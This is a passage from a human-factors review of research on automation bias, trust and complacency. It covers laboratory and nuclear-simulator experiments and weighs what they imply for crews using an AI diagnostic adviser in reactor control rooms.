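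Trust fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average after a wrong recommendation and rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points after a right one. One wrong recommendation therefore offset the gains from roughly three right ones. By the last trial, average trust stood at 57 for the least reliable aid, 74 for the middle one and 82 for the most reliable. The size of these changes did not depend significantly on which aid people had, so the less reliable aids ended with less trust because they failed more often.

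The change in trust also depended on whether the advice changed the participant's answer. When people gave up a right answer for the aid's wrong one, trust fell by 5.0 points. When they kept their right answer, it fell by 3.7, although the aid had made the same mistake. Right advice raised trust by 1.9 points if it corrected a wrong answer and by 1.2 if it only confirmed a right one. Yang and colleagues conclude that trust and self-confidence are probably not independent, although earlier researchers had assumed they were. The smaller loss of trust after harmless errors is a problem for a control room, because a crew that easily catches a false report of a coolant leak may not become much warier of the adviser.

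Nobody has established that reactor operators' trust changes in steps of similar size. If it does, and an adviser is right 99 times in 100, operators would regain their lost trust long before its next error. The steep drop in trust after a failure would then protect the crew only briefly.

Sixty-three of the 75 participants abandoned a correct answer at least once after receiving wrong advice. This shows how persuasive a recommendation can be to someone who is unsure, but it is weak evidence of automation bias because participants could check the advice only against their memory, not against an instrument.

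### Attention and other tasks

Attention is central to Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's theory of complacency and automation bias. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), they reviewed experiments on both, which researchers had mostly treated as separate subjects. They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Operators who regard the system as reliable shift their attention elsewhere, which makes them prone to both omission and commission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency.

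The workload effect goes back to an experiment that Parasuraman published with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993. People without pilot training tracked a target, managed fuel and monitored an automated system that detected and corrected engine faults. When doing all three tasks, they caught only about a third of the automation's failures if its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths if its reliability alternated between high and low. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the reliability was constant. An adviser that works steadily for months may therefore leave a busy crew less prepared for its failures than an erratic one would.

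Fatigue does not always increase automation bias. In a 2011 study by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, participants who had gone a night without sleep verified an aid's diagnoses more carefully than rested participants did. The sleep-deprived participants may have known they were impaired and tried to compensate.

### When checking pays

Withdrawing attention from a reliable system can be sensible. Checking a recommendation pays when the loss that the check can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

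(1 − *R*) × *c* × *L* > *C*

Here *R* is the adviser's reliability, *c* is the chance that a check catches an error, *L* is the loss from acting on wrong advice, and *C* is the loss from making the check, in the same units as *L*. Suppose *c* is 0.8, *L* is 1,000 and *C* is 5. If *R* is 99 per cent, each check prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 8, which is more than *C*, so checking is worthwhile. If *R* is 99.9 per cent, a check prevents an average loss of only 0.8, so checking is not worthwhile. The break-even reliability is 1 − 5/800, or about 99.4 per cent.

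Moray used this kind of reasoning to object to experiments that called people complacent because they missed a failure of the automation. Even an operator who divides attention perfectly between several tasks will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a rare failure occurs. Moray argued that to prove complacency, researchers must work out how often an ideal operator would have looked and show that the real one looked less often. Parasuraman's 1993 experiment, like most from that period, recorded missed failures but not how often people looked.

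The objection is sound as a point about evidence, but it is less reassuring about reactors, where the loss *L* can be very large. If the loss is 100,000 instead of 1,000, checking is worthwhile even at 99.99 per cent reliability, and the expected saving is again 8. Time pressure makes checking less worthwhile, because a minute spent on containment readings is needed more for other tasks when the steam generator is filling.

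Operators also have to guess the adviser's reliability, *R*. An adviser would need about 300 correct diagnoses in a row before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that it was more than 99 per cent reliable, and about 3,000 in a row for 99.9 per cent. No plant has that many disturbances, so the figure would have to come from simulator runs. Reliability also varies with the situation. An adviser that is right 99.9 per cent of the time overall might be right only 90 per cent of the time when a radiation monitor has failed. A check that is usually not worth the effort would then save 80 units and use 5.

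The catch rate *c* is close to zero if the operator checks the advice against the same faulty monitor that misled the adviser. Telling operators to check more often could add work and catch very few errors if they aren't also told which readings are independent of the adviser's.

### Skitka and Mosier's monitoring task

*Automation*, Linda Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that separated the effect of an automated aid from that of ordinary inattention. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a moving circle on target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

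The students faced 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, gave no directive on six and gave a wrong directive on another six. Its users knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The table gives the average number of correct responses.

| What the aid did | Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a right directive | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
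| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong directives. Skitka gives no separate score for the unaided students on the six events where the aid's directives were wrong, but their other scores imply that they got nearly all of them right.

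Even so, people with the aid responded correctly to five more events in every 100 overall than people without it. Correct advice raised their accuracy by about 13 percentage points, and failures of the aid lowered it by about 52, averaged over cases where it stayed silent and cases where it gave a wrong directive. The aid was right on 88 per cent of events and would have stopped helping if its reliability had fallen to about 80 per cent. Wickens and Dixon (2007), who reviewed many experiments, put the usual threshold nearer 70 per cent.

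On average, the students thought that 82 per cent of the aid's directives were right, when the true figure was 94, so overrating the aid does not explain why they followed it. They tracked no better than the unaided group, so it is also hard to defend their behaviour as an efficient way to free attention for tracking. Students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility made more commission errors (correlation 0.66). Those who thought that the aid had often given wrong directives made fewer (−0.44), although Skitka's text describes the opposite relation. People who check more also notice more mistakes, so this second correlation cannot show that doubt made the students check.

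A second experiment tested possible remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They missed an average of 1.85 of six events on which the aid was silent and followed 3.25 of six wrong directives. Neither working in pairs nor seeing the word "Verify" on every directive made a significant difference to either figure. Students told only that they could check the aid followed an average of 3.84 wrong directives. Those told that they must check it followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Students given an explanation of omission and commission errors followed 2.59, a third fewer than those told only that they could check, but still 43 per cent of the wrong directives. The explanation did not reduce omission errors.

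The pairs are a poor model of a reactor crew. The second student had 75 multiplication problems to solve while watching the same screen, and had no separate procedure or source of information. A shift technical advisor at least has a distinct job and is trained for it. A parallel NASA study with two-pilot crews also found automation bias, but it did not test pilots flying alone, so it cannot show whether the second pilot helped.

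### People who look and people who do not

A student who follows a wrong directive may never have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and trusted the aid anyway. Skitka tried to distinguish these explanations with written scenarios that gave every participant the computer's recommendation, the contradicting gauge readings, and the reliability of each. In one scenario, 61 students imagined they were shift supervisors at a nuclear plant. For half of them, the computer recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges showed nothing wrong. For the others, the gauges indicated that a shutdown was needed while the computer reported that all was well.

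Skitka scored the choices from −1, for always following the gauges, to +1, for always following the computer. The average was 0.04, or almost no preference. It was also near zero in scenarios about an aircraft (0.01) and a car (−0.01). The students favoured whichever source called for a shutdown, with an average of 0.36 when that was the computer and −0.38 when it was the gauges. The preference for shutdown was stronger if an overheating core could release radioactivity.

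Skitka concludes that people make commission errors because they do not look at the readings, since the bias disappeared when the readings were in front of them. The scenarios do not fully support this conclusion. The students had no other tasks, and a page of text told them how reliable each source was, which no control room does. Individuals also differed widely even though the average score was zero, with scores in the nuclear scenario spread evenly across the whole scale.

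The preference for action could also partly explain the monitoring results. In the monitoring task, following the aid's wrong directives meant acting, while the correct response to the gauge readings was usually to do nothing. Some of the 65 per cent may therefore reflect an urge to act more than trust in the aid. Labelling a tube rupture as a coolant leak would be a better test of that trust, because both diagnoses require action.

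Experiments with AutoCAMS give stronger evidence on who checks the advice. AutoCAMS simulates a spacecraft's life-support system, and participants must keep oxygen, pressure and other values within limits while doing secondary tasks. When a fault occurs, a diagnostic aid names the cause and suggests a repair. The readings that would confirm or refute the diagnosis appear only when participants call them up, so researchers can log what each person checked. Of the classic laboratory tasks, this one is the most similar to working with an AI adviser in a control room, although people can learn it in hours.

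Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used it in 2008 with 24 participants. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis after a series of correct ones. Participants had generally been complacent, checking fewer readings than they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, but only a minority made the commission error of following the wrong one. Those who did had checked particularly few readings.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found in 2012 that incomplete checking only partly explained why participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Some had not called up all the readings they needed. Others had called up every necessary reading and seen a conflict with the diagnosis, but discounted it. Still others had the contradicting reading on the screen but did not take it in, which the researchers compared to looking without seeing. This contradicts Skitka's conclusion that people go wrong only because they fail to look. The AutoCAMS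 result deserves more weight because the participants were busy and had to find the evidence themselves.

A rule that the crew must check containment pressure would therefore help only a supervisor who would otherwise not look, and not one who sees that the pressure is flat but reasons that the leak is too small to show yet.

Wrong advice does more damage than missing advice. In a 2015 study, *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues gave people a diagnostic aid that worked perfectly for several trials and then failed without warning. The aid disappeared for one group and gave a wrong diagnosis to another. Both failures made people slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. People whose aid disappears at least know that they must diagnose the fault themselves.

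### Training with failures

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had also tested a remedy. Some of their participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others learned only that it could be wrong. The first group checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly, but still not completely. In the 2012 experiments, participants had about 20 good experiences with the aid and one or two failures, and rated their trust five times. Consistent with the earlier result, the failures changed trust and checking more than the successes did.

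Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell asked in 2016 whether the kind of failure matters. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process with an automatic system for repairing faults. The system always worked for one group, misdiagnosed faults for another, and failed to detect them for a third. A week later, everyone spent three hours with a system that made both kinds of error.

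Participants made many more errors from automation bias when the system misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. The bias was especially strong among people who had trained with missed faults and then encountered a misdiagnosis. They had learned to watch for faults the system failed to report and were poorly prepared for a wrong diagnosis. The three groups also had different levels of trust after training, but those differences disappeared during the test session, after a week and some new experience with the system.

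Sauer's evidence suggests that training for failures of the AI adviser should include repeated false diagnoses as well as loss of the adviser. Crews already practise with blank displays and failed sensors, so a plant's training department could easily assume that an hour without the adviser is enough. Neither study shows how long the benefit would last in licensed operators, who return to the simulator for regular training and could get such practice several times a year.

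Parasuraman and Manzey wrote in 2010 that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Some bias did remain in every experiment described here, but explaining the errors to participants cut commission errors by a third in Skitka's experiment, and experiencing failures made participants check more in AutoCAMS. Training is therefore worth having, although a safety case could not rely on it.

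### The lumberjack model

Christopher Wickens, Linda Onnasch and others extended the question from single aids to the degree of automation. Their lumberjack model is named after the saying that the bigger a tree is, the harder it falls. In this model, as automation does more of the work, people perform better and feel less burdened while it functions, but they do worse when it fails because they are less aware of the system's state. An adviser that only identifies a tube rupture would therefore help less when it was right, and do less harm when it was wrong, than one that also chooses the procedure and closes the valves.

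Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, restate the model and the evidence for it from a 2014 meta-analysis led by Onnasch. The meta-analysis combined 18 studies that each compared at least two degrees of automation ("DOA" in the title). Few studies gave effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each study, treating those that did not differ significantly as ties. They used Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1.

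| As the degree of automation rises | Studies | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The evidence for the benefit in routine work is strong. The lighter workload and the loss of situation awareness are less certain, because both results have borderline statistical significance and findings differ between studies. Five of the 11 studies of situation awareness found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

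The sharpest contrast appeared in six studies that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. In these studies, the tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that people who still have to choose the action keep enough understanding to take over. This would favour an adviser that gives only a diagnosis. But the researchers noticed this boundary only after examining the data, and not all six studies measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 comes from very few experiments.

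The meta-analysis also provides limited evidence about wrong advice, because it measured "failure performance" when the automation had broken down completely and people had to do the whole task by hand. It counted commission errors under situation awareness, for which the overall effect was weaker. In the 2012 AutoCAMS experiments, included as one of the 18 studies, the most automated aid left people worst prepared to work by hand, but complacency and automation bias appeared at every degree of automation. Restricting an adviser to diagnosis may therefore protect a crew that loses the adviser but do little for a crew that receives a false diagnosis of a coolant leak.

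Students or other novices took part in 15 of the 18 studies. Experts took part in only three, which involved drones, air traffic control and flying. The results did not differ noticeably between experts and students, but three studies of experts are too few to establish whether the groups differ. None of the 18 studies gave participants the kind of failure training that Bahner tested.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that laboratory experiments can predict what happens in complex workplaces at all. They hold that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind, so researchers should learn about complex systems by observing them instead of extrapolating from the laboratory. They found no lumberjack effect in their test in a nuclear simulator, though Wickens and colleagues dispute that it was a proper test. Wickens and colleagues concede that the 2014 analysis contained few real operators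 in realistic settings, and they consider it an open question whether the model applies in such settings.

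## Reactor simulator experiments with students

Several research groups have had students follow reactor procedures on a simulator while software did part of the work. These tasks are closer to an operator's job than AutoCAMS or the flying task, but the software handles the steps of a written procedure and does not use AI to diagnose faults. Most of the experiments provide evidence about workload, situation awareness and trust but not about automation bias, because the researchers either describe no wrong advice or do not report how students responded to it.

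### Acting with consent or unless stopped

Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, compared two versions of a computerised emergency procedure. In operation by consent, the student had to approve or override the software's result for each step. In operation by exception, the software went ahead unless the student objected within a set time. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues describe the same experiment for the NRC in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, with the same overall workload scores and trust correlations, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. The HPTF is an NRC research programme with simulators at the agency's headquarters and at the University of Central Florida.

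The participants were 45 Central Florida students, with an average age of 21 and no experience of running a reactor. They tried both versions in a scenario in which the plant loses all its alternating-current power. Each run had 25 steps. The student checked the state of a control or instrument in 17 of them, watched a gauge for a change in four, and operated a control in four. Students also had to watch twelve other gauges and tap any that fell below 20 per cent, which happened ten times in each run.

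| Average result | By consent | By exception |
|---|---|---|
| Overall workload (0–100) | 22.2 | 25.4 |
| Time pressure (0–100) | 19.1 | 28.1 |
| Falling gauges noticed | 59% | 65% |
| Time to respond to a falling gauge | 12.5 s | 10.1 s |

Students felt significantly more time pressure when the software acted by exception. Watkins and colleagues suggest this was because students had to keep track of how long they had left to object. Ratings taken during the runs, on a scale of one to five, also rose under operation by exception, from 1.41 to 1.76 for checking and from 1.24 to 1.62 for operating a control. Heart-rate variability was consistent with these ratings.

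Schreck and colleagues nevertheless count the faster response to falling gauges as a sign of lower workload, since a less busy person has more attention to spare. The difference is statistically significant in the journal article but not in the NRC report. Students missed more than a third of the falling gauges under both versions, so neither left them enough attention to do the second job well.

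Schreck and colleagues also compared the consent runs with an earlier student experiment that had no automation. Overall workload was 22 with automation and 31 without it. Automation may not explain the whole difference, because the earlier students worked in crews of three and the later ones worked individually. The earlier group rated the demands of processing speech at 70 out of 100 and the later group rated them at 10, so some of the reduction in workload may have come from having fewer people to talk to.

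### What the trust scores mean

After each run, students completed the twelve-item trust questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. Their average scores were in the mid-50s on a scale from 12 to 84, or about 4.6 out of seven per item, and did not differ significantly between the two versions. Watkins and colleagues conclude that the students trusted the software too little, given that it was right about 90 per cent of the time. This conclusion is weakly supported, because nobody has established what score would be appropriate for a system that is 90 per cent reliable. Students with average scores might have been checking the software as often as the task warranted.

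Before the session, the students had also answered ten questions about their general willingness to rely on automation. Their answers correlated with trust in the software at 0.374 under operation by consent and 0.429 under operation by exception, which means that general willingness accounted for about 14 and 18 per cent of the variation in trust. There were about 45 participants, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. Answers to a separate questionnaire on whether people expect automation to be perfect did not significantly predict trust under either version.

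In what was probably the same experiment, none of the five standard personality traits correlated with workload. Personality did correlate with how competent and useful students thought the automation was under the lower level of automation. We can't tell from either result whether more trusting students checked the automation less.

The software gave an incorrect result on two of the 17 checking steps in each run. During training, the researchers had told students that it was highly reliable but not perfect. These two steps could have provided a direct test of commission errors, but Watkins and colleagues measured performance on the procedure by response time and do not report how often students accepted the wrong results.

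### Six wrong results in 45 steps

Watkins and colleagues' next experiment comes closer to measuring automation bias. In it, 31 students used operation by consent throughout. Each run had the 25 steps of the first experiment plus 20 in which the software proposed a rate for changing the plant's power. The software was wrong on six steps: two checks, one gauge to watch, one control to operate and two power changes. It might report that an open valve was shut or propose a rate above the limit of 50 megawatts per minute. In one run a blue box marked the exact control or instrument the student needed, and in the other it marked a larger area to make the work harder.

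Students got most steps right, but the report does not give the share of wrong results that they accepted. In the easier run, that share was at most 36 per cent. Students handled 95.7 per cent of the 17 checks correctly, so each made 0.72 mistakes on average. If every mistake was an acceptance of one of the two wrong results, students accepted 36 per cent of them (0.72 ÷ 2). If some mistakes were rejections of correct results, the share was lower.

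| Task | Wrong results | Run | Accuracy | Most that students can have accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 2 of 17 | Easier | 95.7% | 36% |
| Checking | 2 of 17 | Harder | 93.1% | 59% |
| Power change | 2 of 20 | Easier | 98.5% | 16% |
| Power change | 2 of 20 | Harder | 96.2% | 38% |

Some students accepted wrong results. Watkins and colleagues correlate the number that each student accepted with the questionnaire responses, which would be impossible if nobody had accepted any. Wrong advice was so rare that accuracy above 90 per cent is compatible with a good deal of automation bias. The experiment also had no unaided group for comparison.

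One of those correlations is this research's closest evidence about who commits the error. In the easier run, students who expected automation to perform very well accepted more power changes above the limit (correlation 0.47). The limit was a fixed number and the panel showed the proposed rate, so they had the information they needed to reject those changes. However, the correlation disappeared in the harder run (−0.05), and it is one of 180 in the same table, about nine of which would look significant by chance alone.

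The report includes a score for "automation dependence", defined as the share of steps on which a student followed the software's recommendation. For checks and power changes, however, the formula adds correct acceptances to correct rejections, so the score is the same as accuracy. A student who approved all 17 checks without looking would score 88 per cent, because 15 of the results were correct. One who looked every time and judged all 17 correctly would score 100 per cent and appear more dependent. The average of 94 per cent for checking therefore does not show heavy reliance, but it also cannot support the researchers' conclusion that there was no general tendency towards complacency.

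The score is more useful for gauge monitoring, where it counts the changes that students reported correctly through the procedure software instead of by tapping the gauge. It rose from 41 per cent in the easier run to 52 per cent in the harder one. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which people rely on automation more when other work competes for their attention. When students had to operate a control, however, the score fell from 78 to 70 per cent, though not significantly.

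Watkins and colleagues also infer that occasional failures did little to reduce trust, because trust was about the same after both runs. But both runs contained six failures, so testing the effect of failures would have required a run without failures, or trust ratings before and after the first failure.

Most of these errors were easier to detect than a wrong diagnosis would be. A student could catch a false report about a valve by looking at that valve, and in the easier run a box showed where it was. To reject the coolant-leak label, a crew has to know which readings are relevant and weigh them together. But a crew may get a second chance to notice the mistake when the plant doesn't respond as expected. The students could not get this chance from the readings, because the researchers had removed the plant's physics from the simulation so that every student saw the same sequence.

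### A tube rupture with three kinds of procedure

Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, used the tube rupture from the running case. Their participants were 20 students of nuclear engineering and related subjects in China, who had a good grounding in how a reactor works but had never operated a plant's controls. After three hours of training and at least three practice runs, each student handled the accident with three kinds of procedure in random order: one on paper, one that showed the same pages on a screen with links between them, and one that also displayed the readings and controls needed for each step.

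Once in each run, the experimenters froze the simulation for three minutes and asked questions to test the students' situation awareness. With the most automated procedure, students performed best and reported the lowest workload. Their average performance score was 21.9 points higher than with paper, but their share of correct answers to the questions was 16.5 percentage points lower. They were worse at recalling current readings (by 19 points) and at predicting what would happen next (by 18 points). Their understanding of what the readings meant did not change significantly, which Qing and colleagues attribute to their engineering education.

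The researchers think that students mostly watched the screen with the procedure and paid less attention to the other three. In the mislabelled tube rupture, a procedure for a coolant leak would display the readings needed for its own steps, while the condenser radiation trend might be on a screen that nobody was watching. Displaying readings automatically could therefore help students follow a correct procedure faster, but it could also make them less likely to question a wrong one.

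Qing and colleagues did not test the second half of that idea, which concerns what happens when automation fails. They describe no run in which the procedure or its readings were wrong, and the students had no diagnosis to make because they had already practised the same accident. The researchers warn that automation can severely impair operators' decisions, but performance scores in their experiment rose with automation. These results match the lumberjack model's predictions for automation that is working.

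Automating more of the decision also appeared to help in a steam generator control task reported by Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*. They used a decision ladder, a diagram of the steps between noticing a signal and acting on it, to build a series of schemes that hand more of those steps to the computer. The two best schemes overall were one in which the computer acts with the operator's agreement and one with high automation. The abstract does not say who took part or mention any trials in which the automation was wrong, so the ranking does not show which scheme would make a wrong action easiest to catch.

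### How far students can stand in for operators

The NRC's researchers designed the Human Performance Test Facility so that students could do simple control-room tasks. They removed 43 per cent of the controls from the students' panels, aiming to make the panels about as complex for a novice as a full set is for an operator. Hughes and colleagues later tested formerly licensed operators, whose workload responses resembled the students', with some differences in detail. Watkins and colleagues take this as support for using students to study workload in tasks that follow a procedure and need no deep understanding of the reactor.

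That is a reasonable use of students, but it doesn't justify using them to study automation bias. The facility has not compared students' trust in automation with that of experienced operators. The workloads were also similar partly because the researchers simplified the panels and chose tasks that novices could do. Those changes removed most of an operator's advantage in spotting a wrong diagnosis.

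Rancor, a microworld from Idaho National Laboratory, simplifies the plant further. Researchers have tested both students and licensed operators on it, partly to learn when data on students' errors can supplement the scarce data from crews. If the two groups performed alike on Rancor, the result might not hold on a more realistic simulator, because a plant that is quick to learn gives operators few chances to use their expertise.

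Hall et al. (2023) used Rancor to compare three types of computerised procedure. Each of the 27 participants used one type for a reactor startup and a loss of feedwater. Some aspects of performance were better with the type that showed plant readings but had no built-in controls. This hints that more automation is not always better, even when it works. Hall et al. did not vary whether the procedures' advice was right, so the experiment does not measure automation bias.

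Watkins and colleagues also defend testing novices by arguing that operators of new reactor designs will lack experience with their equipment too. Those operators will be new to the displays but will still have years of training in how reactors behave. They may also need that knowledge more than before. *Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room With Plant Technology* cites interviews in which operators of conventional and more automated plants indicated that the modern control room requires them to know more.

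Licensed operators could be either more or less prone to automation bias than students. Watkins and colleagues cite a 2015 review by Hoff and Bashir, who found that experienced operators tend to trust and rely on well-designed automation more than novices do. But greater knowledge of a system should also make trust better calibrated, which would help operators reject bad advice. Students and operators may also make errors for different reasons. A student who accepts the coolant-leak label may not know that condenser radiation would show whether it is correct, whereas a licensed operator would know.

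## Full-scope simulator studies with licensed crews

No published experiment appears to have given a licensed crew wrong advice from an AI system in a full-scope simulator. Researchers have studied related situations, in which licensed operators used procedure software while a valve failed, supervised automation that started up a whole plant, read displays that falsely showed a normal state, or followed written procedures that did not fit the event. Unlike the students in the earlier experiments, these operators had years of training in how a reactor behaves and colleagues who could object to a diagnosis.

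### A procedure system at four degrees of automation

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested whether licensed crews fit the lumberjack model, in which more automation helps until the automation fails. According to their *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, the crews did their runs in 2002 at HAMMLAB, the Halden project's simulator laboratory. The experiment was not planned as a test of the model.

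Eight three-operator crews each completed four scenarios with a computerised procedure system. They carried out the procedure manually in one scenario and had a different degree of automation in each of the other three. The researchers randomly paired scenarios with degrees of automation and randomised the order.

Each scenario began with about half an hour of routine testing on the system that relieves pressure in the plant. The crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that the matching relief valves closed again. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The software could not continue because the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step. The best response was to close a block valve paired with the stuck relief valve.

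A disturbance followed, such as a leak in the turbine hall or the loss of a condenser cooling pump, and the relief system had to operate again. The crew needed to close the block valve quickly, before the plant lost too much coolant and cooled too fast. Finally, the reactor tripped automatically, which made the stuck valve matter again.

The researchers measured the crews' response time, task performance and workload. They measured situation awareness with a questionnaire developed at Halden. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of eight plant readings on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted how often these ratings agreed with experts' prior judgement. The operators also rated how well they had cooperated with the automation and how much difficulty being out of the loop had caused them, that is, losing touch with what an automated system is doing.

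| As the degree of automation rose | Lumberjack model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response time after the valve failed | Slower | No significant effect |
| Task performance after the valve failed | Worse | No significant effect |
| Workload | Lower | No significant effect |
| Situation awareness | Lower | Higher |
| Rated cooperation with the automation | Disputed | Lower |
| Rated out-of-the-loop difficulty | Disputed | Higher |

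The rise in situation awareness contradicts the model most directly. The linear trend is statistically significant (p = 0.01) and accounts for 30 per cent of the variation after allowing for differences between operators. A test for any difference between the four conditions was borderline (p = 0.05). The test statistics imply that the researchers analysed the answers of 22 operators individually. Crew members had just been through the same events together, so their answers were not fully independent and the trend is probably less certain than it looks.

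### Five objections from the model's developers

Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections in the same issue of *Human Factors*. Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five in *A Response to Wickens et al. (2019)* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

The most important objection for automation bias is that a valve in the plant failed while the procedure software worked correctly. Wickens and colleagues would have expected runs in which the software disappeared, suggested wrong steps or did not report a critical state of the relief system. They add that software that helps a crew manage plant faults could well improve the crew's handling of a stuck valve, and more so as the software takes over more of the work. Researchers still disagree about whether a plant fault that halts the software counts as an automation failure. Either way, nobody can commit a commission error by following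 correct software, so the experiment provides no evidence on automation bias.

The software also stopped at the step where the valve stuck, which alerted the crew to a problem. Software following the coolant-leak procedure after a tube rupture might run through every step without stopping.

Wickens and colleagues also point out, as Jamieson and Skraaning had, that the study did not measure routine performance. It therefore could not show whether the crews gained anything in routine work, which is half of the trade-off that the model describes. This criticism is correct, but it does not invalidate the study, because researchers can test the other half without measuring routine work.

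Another objection is that the study may have had too little statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. With only eight crews, large differences between crews could have hidden the effect of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that power may have been somewhat low for response time and task performance. They then added comparable data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70), and they estimated the power of the larger analysis at 94 per cent. This answers much of the objection for sizeable effects on average performance, but not for rare errors, because zero failures among eight crews is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly a third.

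Another weakness is that a relief valve stuck open in all four scenarios, so after the first one a crew had reason to expect it. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that using the block valve was far from obvious. Some crews never discovered this solution, and others applied it late or at different points as the disturbances changed. The task therefore stayed hard enough to reveal differences between conditions. But a crew's response to its fourth stuck valve is weak evidence of how it would respond to the first wrong recommendation from an adviser that had always been right.

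The dispute over situation awareness is about what the questionnaire measured. Wickens and colleagues argue that an operator can know a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. They also think the questionnaire partly measures general knowledge of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that freezing a simulator to ask questions disrupts realistic work, and that experienced operators keep a running memory of events that they can report afterwards. Halden's researchers had earlier used eye tracking to measure whether operators looked at the displays that mattered in a scenario. The results correlated with answers to questions asked during simulator freezes, but scoring the eye movements took too much work, so the questionnaire was meant as a practical substitute.

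The main criticism of the questionnaire stands. The earlier result supports eye tracking, not the questionnaire that replaced it, and the operators answered only at the end, when a crew that had been confused for ten minutes might have worked everything out. General knowledge of the plant is a less convincing explanation of the results, because the same operators worked in all four conditions and their knowledge is very unlikely to have changed with the software. More automation probably did change which readings they considered important, but it is unknown whether it helped them know the current values. In the mislabelled tube rupture, for example, an operator could correctly rate containment pressure as very important and still wrongly believe it was rising.

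The last objection is that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings. As automation increased, operators found it harder to cooperate with the system and reported more trouble from being out of the loop. The degree of automation accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the cooperation ratings and 20 per cent in the out-of-the-loop ratings, compared with about 11 per cent for situation awareness, as calculated from the published test statistics. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the model does not predict how operators perceive automation, and that the ratings could reflect unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation.

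Those explanations are plausible, and operators can find a task difficult without making errors. But it is hard to justify dismissing two strong questionnaire results while giving the most weight to a weaker one. The ratings are good evidence that licensed operators noticed a drawback of automation that the performance scores did not capture.

Jamieson and Skraaning base their wider case against the model on other studies whose participants were not students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they list the four such studies from the 2014 meta-analysis beside their own. More automation was associated with better routine performance among airline pilots but worse routine performance in a drone task, and almost every other comparison showed no significant effect.

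Finding no significant effects is weak evidence when the groups are this small. The drone study had six participants, and another had three in each condition. In a third study, 20 air traffic controllers did better with a reliable aid than with no aid. They tended to do worse with an unreliable aid than with none, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). The evidence doesn't establish either that the lumberjack model applies to experts or that expertise protects them.

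### Other experiments at Halden and in France

A similar experiment, run at about the same time on the French utility EDF's FITNESS simulator, did measure routine performance. Participants worked more efficiently with automated procedures when nothing went wrong, and the degree of automation had no effect on their performance after a failure, their situation awareness or their workload. Jamieson and Skraaning count this as further evidence against the lumberjack model. They describe the participants as licensed operators in their summary table, but elsewhere in the same slides they say that most were engineers, that they worked alone and that they did not have to use the procedure system. The test statistics imply that there were only six participants. The gain in routine work is credible, but with so few people the experiment could easily have missed a decline in performance after a failure.

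In 2009, Halden's researchers looked for the out-of-the-loop problem in a much more automated plant. The automation took the reactor from a cold start to half power and monitored it for simple deviations. The operators, who had never worked with automation that actively controlled the whole plant, had to help when systems failed.

The researchers expected such a high degree of automation to produce lapses. They looked for drops in situation awareness and task performance, examined video and simulator logs, and interviewed the crews. An expert also watched the runs and pressed a button to record when a crew fell out of the loop and when it recovered. The researchers narrowed the possible lapses in stages to 17 probable ones, which experts then analysed in detail. Jamieson and Skraaning report that the expected loss of performance did not occur.

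This method was better at rejecting false alarms than at detecting complacency, which has few visible effects as long as the automation works. The operators were also new to this kind of automation, so they may have watched it more closely than they would after a year. The experiment also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity, so it is hard to tell what kept the crews in the loop.

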